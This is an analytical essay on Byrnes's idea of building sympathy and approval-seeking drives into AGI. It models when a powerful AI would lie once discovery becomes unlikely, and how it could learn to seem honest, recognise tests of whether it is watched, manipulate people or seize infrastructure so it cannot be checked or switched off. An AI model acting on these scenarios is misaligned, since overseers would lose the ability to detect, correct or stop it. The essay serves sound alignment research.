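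Byrnes illustrates the result with a thought experiment. Omega, an all-powerful being, offers him a button that would put a slightly annoying speck of dust in the eye of an alien. The alien is so far away that nothing it does can ever affect him. In exchange, Omega will permanently protect 100,000 people from HIV. Byrnes presses the button, knowing that nobody will ever find out. Omega comes back every day with a worse deal. On the tenth day, Byrnes refuses to vaporise a planet of billions of happy, peaceful aliens in exchange for a small bubble tea for his spouse.

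Byrnes compares himself to an AI whose rewards in training depend only on its visible behaviour. The AI breaks a small rule, nobody notices, and it still gets its reward. It learns that it can benefit from breaking rules unnoticed, and moves on to worse things. Byrnes also got away with pressing the first button, but with the later ones, the thought of suffering aliens is as immediately unpleasant to him as stubbing a toe. The aliens can neither help nor harm him. They may not even have faces, so his predictor must have learned about people and then generalised.

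Byrnes at first gave much of the credit to the pause in learning. He later decided this was a mistake, because a pause alone leads to things like phobias rather than kindness. It matters more that the reward depends on whether he believes the aliens are happy.

The thought experiment is weak evidence about people in general, since it is based on how one man thinks he would react. A commenter objected that for most of history almost nobody minded slavery, even when they saw slaves suffer every day. On this view, sympathy for distant aliens comes more from culture than from instinct. Both could contribute, because the circuit makes such sympathy possible but doesn't guarantee it. It is also unclear how much of the refusal comes from sympathy. Aliens vaporised in an instant don't suffer, so Byrnes would have to be reacting to the loss of their happiness or to something else, such as the kind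 of person he wants to be.

### What the evidence supports

Byrnes is very confident about the innate detectors and learned predictors. He feels fairly good about his account of how the brain reads other people's feelings. He calls the sympathy circuit speculative and oversimplified at best, and he can only guess where in the hypothalamus its parts might be.

The detectors have the best support, because nearly all animals treat members of their own species differently from other things, for example when they mate, fight or raise young. Byrnes also cites experiments with rats. In Márquez et al. (2015), rats helped other rats by choosing a particular arm of a maze. In Bartal et al. (2014), rats freed trapped rats only when they felt friendly towards them, which fits a circuit with a friend-or-enemy setting. But Byrnes points out that a rat might just find another rat's happy squeaks rewarding,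 without any of the machinery for reading feelings.

The people born without a sense of pain underestimated injuries when the victim showed no reaction. This result provides a little support for the second predictor, but other theories predict it too.

A direct test would be to find a face detector in the brainstem and trace its connections to the person signal. Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle the matter, because he could easily explain almost any result. That is also a weakness of the theory. A designer could still use the circuit as a blueprint even if human brains work differently, but human experience would then be a weaker guide to how the agent would behave.

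### Looking away

Sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, and helping is only one way to stop the unpleasantness. *Social drives 1* lists five others. One can stop thinking about the sufferer, or see them as a thing, an enemy or someone unimportant, or decide that they are fine. Taking a friend for whom f and a are both 1, the formula gives these values:

| What the agent does about a miserable friend | Sympathy reward afterwards |
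|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 |
| Makes the friend happy | 1 |
| Stops thinking about the friend | 0 |
| Sees the friend as a thing | 0 |
| Sees the friend as unimportant (a = 0.1) | −0.1 |
| Sees the friend as an enemy | 1 |
| Decides that the friend is happy | 1 |

The reward for making the friend happy is only 1 higher than the reward for looking away, so an agent with no other motives will look away if helping means giving up something worth 2. Deciding that the friend is already happy gives the agent the same reward as making her happy and takes much less work.

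An agent that judged such a plan by its present desires would reject it, for the same reason that it would refuse to set w to 0. But people rarely plan to deceive themselves. Byrnes thinks that more pleasant thoughts tend to win out over less pleasant ones, so a person can drift into believing that the beggar is probably lazy without deciding to. Foresight doesn't prevent this kind of drift, because an agent can only reject changes that it notices.

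Experiments confirm that people often avoid empathy. In 2019, the psychologist Daryl Cameron and colleagues reported 11 studies with 1,204 participants, who chose repeatedly between two decks of cards. One deck asked them to feel what a person in a photograph was feeling, and the other asked them to describe the person objectively. On average, they picked the empathy deck about 35% of the time, although choosing it didn't commit them to giving money or help.

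Cameron's participants also avoided empathy when the people in the photographs were happy, which a wish to escape displeasure can't explain. They found empathy hard work, and the avoidance disappeared when the researchers led them to think they were good at empathy. An agent that read feelings effortlessly would lack this reason to avoid empathy, though it might still avoid it to escape displeasure.

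People can also avoid feeling empathy when they expect helping to take a lot of effort. In a 1994 experiment by Shaw, Batson and Todd, students could choose which version of a homeless man's appeal to hear. Those who expected a request for a lot of help were less willing to hear the version more likely to arouse empathy. Greater ability should weaken this motive to avoid empathy, since a robot that can cure an illness in a minute, for example, has little reason to avoid the patient.

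But a more capable agent also knows about more suffering. A robot on one ward meets thirty patients, while an agent that runs a country's hospitals has records on millions, many of whom it can't cure. Looking away from those patients may be the agent's only relief. This is easy, because it can manage them through tables of figures that never trigger its person signal. A cleverer agent can also think of better arguments that the patients are fine.

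Byrnes finds it puzzling that people pay attention to a suffering friend at all. He suggests that anxiety draws their attention back, that they love their friends and enjoy thinking about people, and that they like to seem compassionate. Designers could copy some of this by rewarding an agent for paying attention to people. They could also stop it from seeing anyone as an enemy by leaving out spite, but Byrnes warns that this might damage the second predictor, because an agent that had never felt spite might not recognise it in others. He suggests that a very low level of spite, or spite only during training, might be enough.

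The opposite mistake is to sympathise with things that can't suffer. Byrnes gives a silly example, teddy bears, and a real one, Blake Lemoine, an engineer who tried to help Google's chatbot LaMDA. A powerful agent that made this mistake could give teddy bears resources that people need. Detectors tuned to human faces and speech would reduce the risk, but the agent would then care about animals only as far as people wanted it to.

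### Happiness against people's wishes

An agent can raise p without deceiving itself by making people happier than they want to be. Byrnes points out that sympathy gives people some motivation to slip antidepressants into an unhappy friend's drink, or to put her in a machine that gives her a lifetime of pleasant illusions. People don't have such a machine, and most feel little temptation to do these things because other motives, such as respect for her wishes, are stronger.

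Byrnes expects that a powerful agent moved by sympathy alone would maximise bliss, perhaps by strapping everyone to tables and giving them heroin. It might even replace humanity with whatever arrangement of matter feels the most pleasure. The agent's reward would favour these outcomes because it measures how people feel and leaves out what they choose.

The obvious remedy is to combine sympathy with respect for people's wishes, a motive that Byrnes derives from Approval Reward. In a dialogue with himself, he reasons that some intermediate strength of sympathy should be useful, since very strong sympathy would overwhelm everything else and very weak sympathy would do nothing, but he admits that nobody knows what that strength is.

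A strength of sympathy that works in a weak agent may fail as the agent grows more capable. Suppose that respect for a person's wishes counts for 1 against drugging her, and sympathy counts for 0.1 in favor per unit of pleasure the drug adds. If the drug adds 5 units, sympathy counts for 0.5, so the agent leaves her alone. If the agent invents a drug that adds 50 units, sympathy counts for 5, so the agent drugs her. Respect would still prevent this only if its weight grew as well, or if it ruled out drugging her no matter how much pleasure the drug gave.

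Byrnes also considers a slower route, in which the agent never breaks a norm but gradually shifts people's norms towards accepting constant bliss. He answers that an agent that respected those norms would notice what it was doing and object. This is plausible if the agent thinks far ahead about norms as well as happiness.

Overriding someone's wishes is sometimes justified. Rousse (2026), in *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, discusses the writer Brian Christian's point that carers often act against what a person wants now for the sake of her good. For example, a parent might make a child practise reading despite his complaints. But a good carer does this to help the person become capable of running her own life, and Sympathy Reward rewards the agent for this only if it shows in how that person feels.

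An agent could therefore harm people without forcing anything on them. The computer scientist Stuart Russell worries that people who leave everything to machines will lose the knowledge they need to maintain their own civilisation. Rousse argues that they could also lose the ability to care about anything, because caring takes skills that need practice, such as committing oneself without knowing how things will turn out. A sympathetic agent might solve every problem in a woman's day, pleasing her each time, until she had nothing left that she wanted to do. A more capable agent would solve more of her problems. Rousse gives no measurements, so it is hard to say how quickly this would happen, but nothing in the formula for sympathy would prevent it.

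### The updating dilemma

Byrnes describes an unsolved problem he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma", which is whether an agent's desires should keep updating. The dilemma applies to sympathy too, and both options, updating and not updating, get worse as the agent's abilities and understanding grow.

If the agent keeps learning, it can start to exploit flaws in its reward signal. Suppose it takes smiles and cheerful voices as signs that people are happy. A weak agent can get more smiles only by pleasing people, so the flaw hardly matters. A stronger one might threaten people until they smile, or alter them so that they can't stop smiling.

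If the agent stops learning, its sympathy may date from a time when everyone it knew had a face and a body. Later it may come to think of people as patterns of activity in brains, or meet someone who has moved her mind to a computer. Its old idea of a person might not cover these cases, so the agent might feel nothing for the people involved.

Human sympathy is a compromise because its predictor keeps learning, but only around other people. This works well for humans, who meet each other often and whose understanding of the world changes slowly. An agent that worked alone for years might revise its whole understanding of the world without once updating its idea of a person.

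A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* was more optimistic, pointing out that models such as Claude already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral cases. Byrnes answers this kind of objection by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, so cases that seem strange to us may be familiar to a model. He expects truly new cases to arise, just as much of today's world would be new to an ancient Egyptian. Some researchers expect an agent facing such cases to wipe out humanity, while others expect it to go wrong gradually or just produce a less good future.

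In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes leans towards letting the agent keep learning, since people do the same. He hopes early agents could work on the problem before radical new technologies arrive, and that an agent would use its foresight to protect the values it cares about most. But he notes that careful philosophical thought alone can transform an agent's understanding, so delaying new technology would be only a partial solution.

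### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who proposed mortal computation, wants AI agents to have a built-in drive to care for people as a mother cares for her baby. His reason, which he gave at a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, was that smart agents would soon try to stay alive and gain more control (Fortune, 2025). The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *'They're going to be much smarter than us'* quotes him as saying, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants." He called a mother and her baby the only example of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one.

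A maternal drive leads the stronger to care for the weaker, and a baby's helplessness is part of what moves its mother. In Byrnes's circuit, by contrast, the agent tends to feel less sympathy for people who can't affect its life. An agent with a maternal drive would have no less reason to care about people as the gap in capability between it and them widened, which is an advantage over an exact copy of ordinary human sympathy.

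Giving an AI built-in sympathy like a mother's doesn't solve the other problems. In an interview with Zhao (2025), Hinton explained that a mother can't tolerate the sound of her baby crying. She can stop hearing it by feeding the baby, but also by closing the door or sedating the baby. The comparison also becomes less accurate over time, because babies grow up and most mothers want them to, whereas people would stay weaker than the AI permanently.

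Fei-Fei Li, another leading AI researcher, called the proposal "the wrong way to frame it", according to ABC 17 News. Futurism's *Mommy Issues* questions whether maternal instinct exists at all. If mothers learn much of their devotion, there is less of an innate drive to copy. TechCentral.ie complains that the metaphor stands in for an engineering answer that nobody has. It also reports the philosopher Paul Thagard's objection that maternal instincts depend on human chemistry and physiology. That objection shows why nobody can simply transfer the instinct to a machine, but it doesn't rule out a different mechanism that does the same job.

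The AI researcher Yann LeCun agrees with Hinton that AI needs something like instincts. He would hardwire objectives such as empathy and subservience to people, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. Subservience would make it harder for an agent to impose happiness on people who refused it, but Hinton doubts that machines much smarter than us would stay subservient.

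Hinton has said that most AI mothers wouldn't want to lose their maternal instinct, because they wouldn't want us to die. But according to EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026), in October 2026 he questioned whether the instinct could last in a system that changes its own code.

In *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Balogh (2026) reverses the idea by having a "mother" program raise a "child" network to care for others. In a small simulated world, the child can bring people water or work on a task of its own. It learns to score each action from 0 to 1 by its effect on the other person. Leaving a request unmet too long scores 0.2, and giving poisoned water scores 0. If any action scores at least 0.5, a veto blocks every action that scores below 0.5.

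The veto holds however much the child's own task is worth, but if each action's value were multiplied by its score instead, a valuable enough task could outweigh a low score. For example, suppose bringing water to a thirsty person is worth 3 to the child and scores 1, while neglecting the person scores 0.2. The child will then neglect the person for any task worth more than 15, because 15 × 0.2 is 3. A veto of this kind would also keep growing sympathy from outweighing respect for people's wishes, if the score counted forced pleasure as harm.

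Balogh also tests a third answer to the updating dilemma. The network keeps learning, but it accepts each learning step only if it can still recover all the required judgements by a safe margin. Across 486 test episodes, protected networks did no avoidable harm. But the water world has only 27 kinds of situation, so the designer can list every judgement that has to survive. The guarantee covers only the kinds of world the designer has described, and it fails when the description leaves out something that matters. There is also no general proof that the child would choose to keep the veto.

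### What greater ability changes

Some of sympathy's failures come from a lack of knowledge, and those should become rarer as an agent learns more. For example, people can exploit a sympathetic agent by pretending to be upset, but a perceptive agent is harder to fool. An agent may also give others what it would like itself. A robot that works best in silence might leave a lonely patient alone. Better knowledge of people should help here too, but Byrnes now suspects that this habit comes partly from thoughts interfering with each other. If so, it could persist even in a very intelligent agent.

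Imposed pleasure and the exploitation of flawed signals get worse as the agent grows more capable. The agent already understands what people want but is pursuing a slightly different goal, so more intelligence only helps it find more ways to achieve that goal. Stale reactions also get worse, because they become less useful as the agent's understanding changes. Looking away should become rarer where the agent can easily help, but more tempting where it learns of suffering it can't relieve.

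None of these failures requires the agent to lose its own needs. A hungry agent with enough power could also drug people against their will. Security itself could cause only one of them, fading concern for those who can't affect the agent, and that one is probably the easiest to prevent by design.

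## The wish for approval when no one can hold the agent to account

A powerful agent moved only by sympathy might drug people to make them happy. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain it, because most people would think badly of an agent that drugged them. But other people's opinions restrain us partly because those people can find out what we have done and make us regret it. They might be unable to do either if the agent is far more capable than they are.

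### How approval turns into pride

In Byrnes's account, Approval Reward comes from the same circuit as Sympathy Reward. When Zoe is miserable because her bicycle is broken, the circuit makes her friend feel bad for her, and when she is upset with him for breaking it, the circuit makes him feel bad about what he did. The rough formula is still f × a × p, but p now measures how the other person feels about the agent. The factors f and a still depend on whether she is a friend and how much seems to be at stake with her, so approval counts most when it comes from people one likes and considers important. Byrnes gives the example of 13-year-olds, who copy 17-year-olds and ignore 40-year-olds.

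The simplest result is that people seek credit and avoid blame. At best, this is a wish to help others get what they want, but at worst it leads people to flatter their superiors and hide their mistakes.

People can also enjoy approval when nobody else is there. According to *Social drives 1*, a thought alone can produce reward in a human brain, which rarely happens in artificial systems that learn from reward. A woman who wears what her friends admire can enjoy their approval just by imagining that they see her. Byrnes guesses that some people do something like this 10,000 times a day, mostly without noticing, and he thinks this pleasure is sometimes what we call pride.

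Pride affects who people think they are. Suppose a man enjoys both reading in bed and walking alone. He will probably think of the walks as what he really wants and the reading as a weakness if his friends admire outdoor life, and the reverse if they admire learning. According to Byrnes, this happens because thinking about oneself usually involves imagining how one looks to others, so such thoughts feel good or bad depending on what one's friends would think.

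In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), Byrnes estimates that about 99% of people want to follow and enforce social norms as an end in itself, not only when it benefits them. The pride they feel in doing so is an immediate reward. Someone saving up for a car, for example, can feel proud of each deposit months before she has the car.

*The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* similarly proposes that approval and disapproval have helped to pass on norms since early in human history by acting as reward and punishment. *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* describes another possibility, a dedicated "norm system" in the mind that picks up local rules and makes a person follow them and punish people who break them. If that system supplies its own motivation, human honesty may depend less on approval than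 Byrnes thinks. A designer who copied only Approval Reward might then leave out what keeps people honest.

### If honesty depends on getting caught

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes imagines a pessimist and an optimist debating whether Approval Reward could keep a very powerful agent honest. The pessimist's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Approval Reward makes an agent honest and helpful because the agent expects people to think badly of it otherwise.
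2. People can think badly of it for something only if they find out.
3. An agent far more capable than people can make plans that they have no chance of discovering.
4. So when such an agent would gain from one of these plans, Approval Reward gives it no reason to hold back.

Byrnes finds some support for the first premise in his own experience. When he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines someone catching him and the shame he would feel. He imagines this because it could happen. To an agent that had planned its lie well enough, the idea of being caught might make no sense.

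To put this in numbers, suppose that a lie gains the agent g, that people discover it with probability q, and that discovery brings shame worth S. If fear of discovery is the agent's only reason for honesty, it tells the truth when

q × S > g

With S at 100 and g at 1, a 2% chance of discovery keeps the agent honest, but a 0.1% chance does not.

An agent could also want people to know about it and admire it. The pessimist points out that a powerful enough agent wouldn't have to earn this admiration. It could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel far more adoration than any human can now. Powerful people already do something milder when they surround themselves with flatterers. Byrnes suggests that they do this because approval is pleasant and they can choose their company. Their subordinates also want the approval of someone important, so even frank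 people may start to flatter. Byrnes has felt this pull himself when talking to famous people he admires.

### The judge in one's head

The optimist replies that people also care about how they behave, whether or not anyone finds out. Byrnes explains how this could work in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* (2026). (IDA is an earlier proposal for training AI.) In his example, Alex greatly admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex would love Hugh to praise his honesty, and could get that praise by tricking him. But when Alex considers the trick, he imagines Hugh being appalled, so the plan immediately feels bad, even if Alex is sure it would work.

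Alex judges a plan to change Hugh's opinion by the standards Hugh has now, much as the agent that refuses to set w to 0 judges that change by its present values. The same reasoning counts against brainwashing Hugh, since he wouldn't want that. Byrnes accepts that Alex might still carry out the trick if his other motives were strong enough.

The judge does not have to exist. Some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon hero. A cartoon hero can't catch anyone lying, and nobody can brainwash him into approving. Byrnes also thinks some people stick to their idea of themselves even when they are sure the people they care about most will despise them for it. If he is right, the first premise is false for these people, because they don't need to expect actual disapproval from anyone.

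Byrnes noticed that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't much mind. Yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with someone in public when he knows they will think less of him for it, as long as he's confident that he is right. Someone who mainly feared disapproval should worry less about the lie and more about the disagreement. Byrnes concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing at that. This is one man's introspection, but it shows how to tell such pride from a fear of disapproval.

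If pride makes a lie unpleasant by an amount P whether or not anyone discovers it, the agent tells the truth when

P + q × S > g

An agent with a P of 2 would then refuse to lie for a gain of 1 even if q were zero. If P is zero, the agent is honest only while q is high enough. Byrnes warns that such an agent will wait until it has a very good plan.

Ordinary training could easily produce such an agent. Suppose a designer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want her to notice it following them. Approval Reward could do better because it responds to the agent's thoughts, so a lie can feel bad before anyone could discover it.

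### Whether pride needs other people

The pessimist accepts that pride can work in the short term but doubts that it lasts without real approval and a real chance of being caught. People's behavior can deteriorate when they have no social contact or have unchecked power over others. Byrnes compares the unease of breaking a norm in secret to the anxiety of sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside. Someone who knows that the spider can't get out still feels anxious at first, but the anxiety may eventually fade.

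An agent's pride might fade in the same way if it learned from its lies. Suppose that each undiscovered lie reduces P by a tenth, and that q is now zero. An agent with a P of 2 never lies for a gain of 1, so small temptations don't reduce its pride, but it does lie for a gain of 3. After seven such lies, P has fallen to 0.96, and the agent will lie for a gain of 1 as well. Several large temptations could therefore make an agent willing to lie for small gains.

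The optimist suggests finding out why human pride needs this contact with reality, if it does, and changing that part of the agent's design. The pessimist expects the updating dilemma to make this difficult. If real people never influence the agent's pride, the agent's idea of honesty may go out of date as its understanding of the world changes.

An imagined judge can also be mistaken. A commenter on the Alex and Hugh example pointed out that if imagined approval drifts from what is good, nothing corrects it. Byrnes answered that he was studying how human pride works and not yet proposing a design. If an agent invents a technology that Hugh could never have understood, it can also hardly imagine what Hugh would think of it. Byrnes notes that Jesus never evaluated string theory, though wanting his approval might still affect a string theorist's day-to-day behavior. That seems right for honesty,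 which applies to almost any subject, but wanting Hugh's approval wouldn't help the agent judge whether its invention was dangerous.

People can even change whose approval they want. A commenter on *6 reasons* described replacing the imagined person whose approval mattered with a fictional type of their own choosing. They then began to feel proud of acting for personal gain, which they had almost never felt before. This is a single anonymous report, but it suggests that an agent could corrupt its pride without changing its reward function, just by admiring someone else. Byrnes has "strong concerns" about whether Approval Reward would work in a very capable AI, though he knows of no proof that it couldn't.

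### Two ways to become proud of honesty

Byrnes concludes that some kinds of pride could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they form in the right way. He describes two ways pride can form, using the example of Bob, who is proud of being a wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" version, Bob becomes a connoisseur because the people he admires think highly of connoisseurs, and he feels proud of it. In the "desire-first" version, Bob already loves the taste of wine, and this love gradually becomes part of how he sees himself.

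Byrnes can partly explain the second version. Bob finds wine exciting, so he also finds it exciting to hear someone talk about it in great detail, and he comes to admire that person. Approval Reward then makes him proud of being the sort of person they would like. His own enjoyment of wine may also affect his sense of how other people see him. Byrnes is unsure how this would work, but if the effect doesn't depend on a false belief, greater intelligence wouldn't necessarily remove it.

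With the person-first route, designers could use face-recognition software to choose whose approval rewards the agent, whereas parents can't choose whom their teenagers admire. But designers can't easily choose what the agent learns from that approval. Suppose Hugh praises an agent for 100 answers, of which 80 are honest and 20 merely sound good to him. Pleasing Hugh explains all 100 rewards and honesty explains only 80, so the agent is likely to learn to please him, even if that means lying. Seeming honest is also easier to learn than being honest, because Hugh's reaction depends more directly on how honest the agent seems.

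Designers could try to stop this learning while the agent was still earning approval honestly. Byrnes doubts there would be such a period, because he expects the agent to learn the problematic ways of getting approval first.

He prefers the desire-first route, which starts from a built-in dislike of confusion and a pleasure in understanding. An agent that loved clear explanations might come to admire people who give them, and then take pride in giving honest ones itself. He thinks his own scrupulousness about honesty developed this way, and admits he may prefer the route partly because it is familiar. But following a human example also lets designers use human experience to predict what might go wrong.

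This pride seems better suited to an agent that nobody can catch, because confusion is unpleasant whether or not anyone is watching. But an agent can understand the world well while deceiving everyone else about it. The step from enjoying clarity to being proud of sharing it is what keeps the agent honest, and Byrnes understands that step least. Honesty is also different from care. A robot proud of its honesty might give a patient an accurate diagnosis and then leave her to cope alone.

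Another of Byrnes's examples is closer to care. Everyone learns that it is good to be around people who are compassionate towards them and those they care about, and this grows into a widespread pride in being compassionate. But an agent that had always been secure would gain little from other people's compassion. It could take the same route only if it already cared about someone who did benefit. So this route to pride in compassion may depend on need, unlike the route from a dislike of confusion to honesty.

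### Whether goals wear down norms

An agent that is proud of respecting people's norms may also have goals those norms forbid, which gives it a reason to change the norms slowly. If it persuaded people each year to drop 1% of their remaining objections to a life of constant drugged bliss, about 63% of the objections would be gone after a century. Each year's change might look harmless by the standards of the year before, much as an agent could reduce w to zero in small steps.

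The optimist answers that such an agent would notice the changes and object. The pessimist replies that the changes needn't be deliberate. Human culture has drifted a long way with barely any forethought, as people responded to whatever brought local benefits. The optimist counters that nobody is in charge of human culture, whereas a single very powerful agent could see where the changes were leading.

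The pessimist then objects that the optimist is inconsistent about pride. Pride was supposed to be safer than a goal because it concerns how the agent acts now, but the optimist also relies on it to make the agent protect the future. This objection is serious because an agent that wants to protect honesty for the next hundred years may have a reason to lie today. The optimist answers that an agent can see its life as a story in which cooperating with people now and helping to bring about a good future both play a part. But as the pessimist says, the two will sometimes conflict, and the optimist's answer does not guarantee which one the agent will put first.

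Byrnes ends up thinking the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle. He still thinks erosion is a real danger, because avoiding it depends on balancing the agent's goals and its pride, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

### What power does to people

If unchecked power usually makes people worse, it might do the same to an agent modelled on people. Psychologists have mostly studied this effect by making people feel powerful for a few minutes.

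Galinsky, Magee and colleagues (2006) reported four experiments and a correlational study in *Power and Perspectives Not Taken*. In the first experiment, participants drew the letter E on their own foreheads. Those the researchers had led to feel powerful were more likely to draw it so that it read correctly from their own point of view and backwards to anyone facing them. In two other experiments, powerful participants were less likely to allow for other people not knowing what they knew. But Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016) repeated the research with students at many universities in *Many Labs 3* and found no evidence that power affects perspective taking. FORRT's entry for the 2006 paper lists only this replication, which counts as a failure.

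The Association for Psychological Science's *Power Can Literally Go to Your Head* describes an experiment in which Jeremy Hogeveen, Michael Inzlicht and Sukhvinder Obhi looked for an effect of power in the brain. They randomly assigned people to write about a time they had power over someone, a time someone had power over them, or what they had done the day before. Everyone then watched a video of a person squeezing a rubber ball. The researchers used magnetic pulses to the brain to measure how strongly each viewer's motor system responded, as if the viewer were making the movement too. People who had written about having power showed a weaker response than those who had written about lacking it. Inzlicht and Obhi add in the New York Times that the more power people expressed in their essays, the weaker the response was.

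Responding less to the sight of a ball being squeezed is very different from not caring about someone in pain. Later experiments with a related measure found no effect of power. People tend to copy movements they see, so they make a movement faster when they see a matching one than when they see a different one. *Status and Power Do Not Modulate Automatic Imitation of Intransitive Hand Movements* reports that this tendency was about the same in people led to feel powerful and people led to feel powerless. The powerful group reacted more slowly overall, perhaps because they were paying less attention or were less motivated.

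The method may be weak. An earlier study found that a brief exercise to make people feel powerful improved their golf and darts by more than 0.7 standard deviations, a surprisingly large effect. But *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)* concluded that power may have little or no effect on such skills. Researchers still use similar exercises. In *The impact of power on implicit attitudes toward violence* (2026), for example, participants wrote about 200 words on a time when they had controlled or influenced others.

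Even a reliable result from such an exercise would show only how a brief feeling of power affects attention or motivation. Random assignment can show that the feeling caused the change, but the participants gain no real power over anyone, and the experiment is soon over. Inzlicht and Obhi say that a manipulation like theirs can't fundamentally change someone's capacity for empathy. They take their result to mean that powerful people lack the motivation to care, but hand movements are weak evidence for that. The failed replications also give little reassurance about someone who rules a country for decades.

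The optimist in Byrnes's dialogue says that Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, stayed fairly sane and humble. Not everyone would agree, since his government detained political opponents without trial. The optimist also picked a single example to make a point, and Lee never had absolute power. Worse rulers wouldn't settle the question either, because people who fight their way to the top may have been unusually ruthless from the start.

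No ruler has been in the position the pessimist imagines. Even a dictator has to sleep, and he relies on guards who could turn against him and officials who know what he has done. Historical cases can show how people behave when others have little power over them, but humans have no experience of an agent that nobody could detect or stop.

### Needing people and answering to them

Needing people and having to answer to them are different reasons for treating them well, and an agent can have one without the other. A robot that relies on a nurse to charge it may be able to lie to her without any risk that she finds out. Another robot may have its own power supply but work in a hospital where inspectors check everything it does.

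| | People can find out what the agent does and respond | People can't find out or can't respond |
|---|---|---|
| The agent needs people | It has reasons to keep them well and to be honest with them | It has a reason to keep them useful, but it can deceive them |
| The agent doesn't need people | It has a reason to behave well wherever they might find out | Need and fear of exposure give it no reason to treat them well |

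Care based on dependence ends when helping no longer benefits the agent, as in the threshold model. Fear of disapproval stops motivating the agent when q becomes too small, or when people's disapproval matters so little to the agent that S shrinks. Pride can remain after both motives have gone, as long as P doesn't depend on either.

A capable agent might lose both reasons at about the same time, because some abilities remove both. Skill at planning, for example, helps it build a reliable supply of spare parts and hide what it is doing. If it took control of a hospital's generators and computer records, it would no longer need the staff to keep it running, and they could no longer check on it or switch it off.

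Byrnes's remark that 99% of people want to enforce norms is less reassuring when no one can hold the agent to account. In human society, that majority can usually find and remove the few who cheat, because nobody is vastly more powerful than everyone else put together. The majority might have no way to discipline an agent that powerful.

Power could also weaken pride itself. An exact copy of human Approval Reward might fade, as sympathy might, towards people who can't affect the agent's life, so the agent might care less about Hugh's opinion once Hugh could do nothing to it. It might start to admire other AIs instead, as another commenter on the Alex and Hugh example feared. Designers could fix *a* at a high value for people, as they could for sympathy, but the agent might still learn to want the appearance of honesty.

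While others can still hold an agent to account, its behaviour may not reveal which motive it has. An agent with a P of 5 and no fear of discovery resists the same temptations as one with no pride and a q × S of 5. They start to behave differently only when q falls. Designers could test for the motive by making an agent believe nobody is watching, but a very capable agent might recognise the test.

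People might learn more by reading the agent's thoughts. If they could do this reliably, they could disapprove of a plan to deceive them before the agent carried it out, however clever the plan was. In *6 reasons*, Byrnes says this could in principle get around many of the usual arguments that AI is hard to make safe, but he sets it aside because it has other problems. One likely problem is that people may find agents' thoughts harder to understand as agents become more capable.
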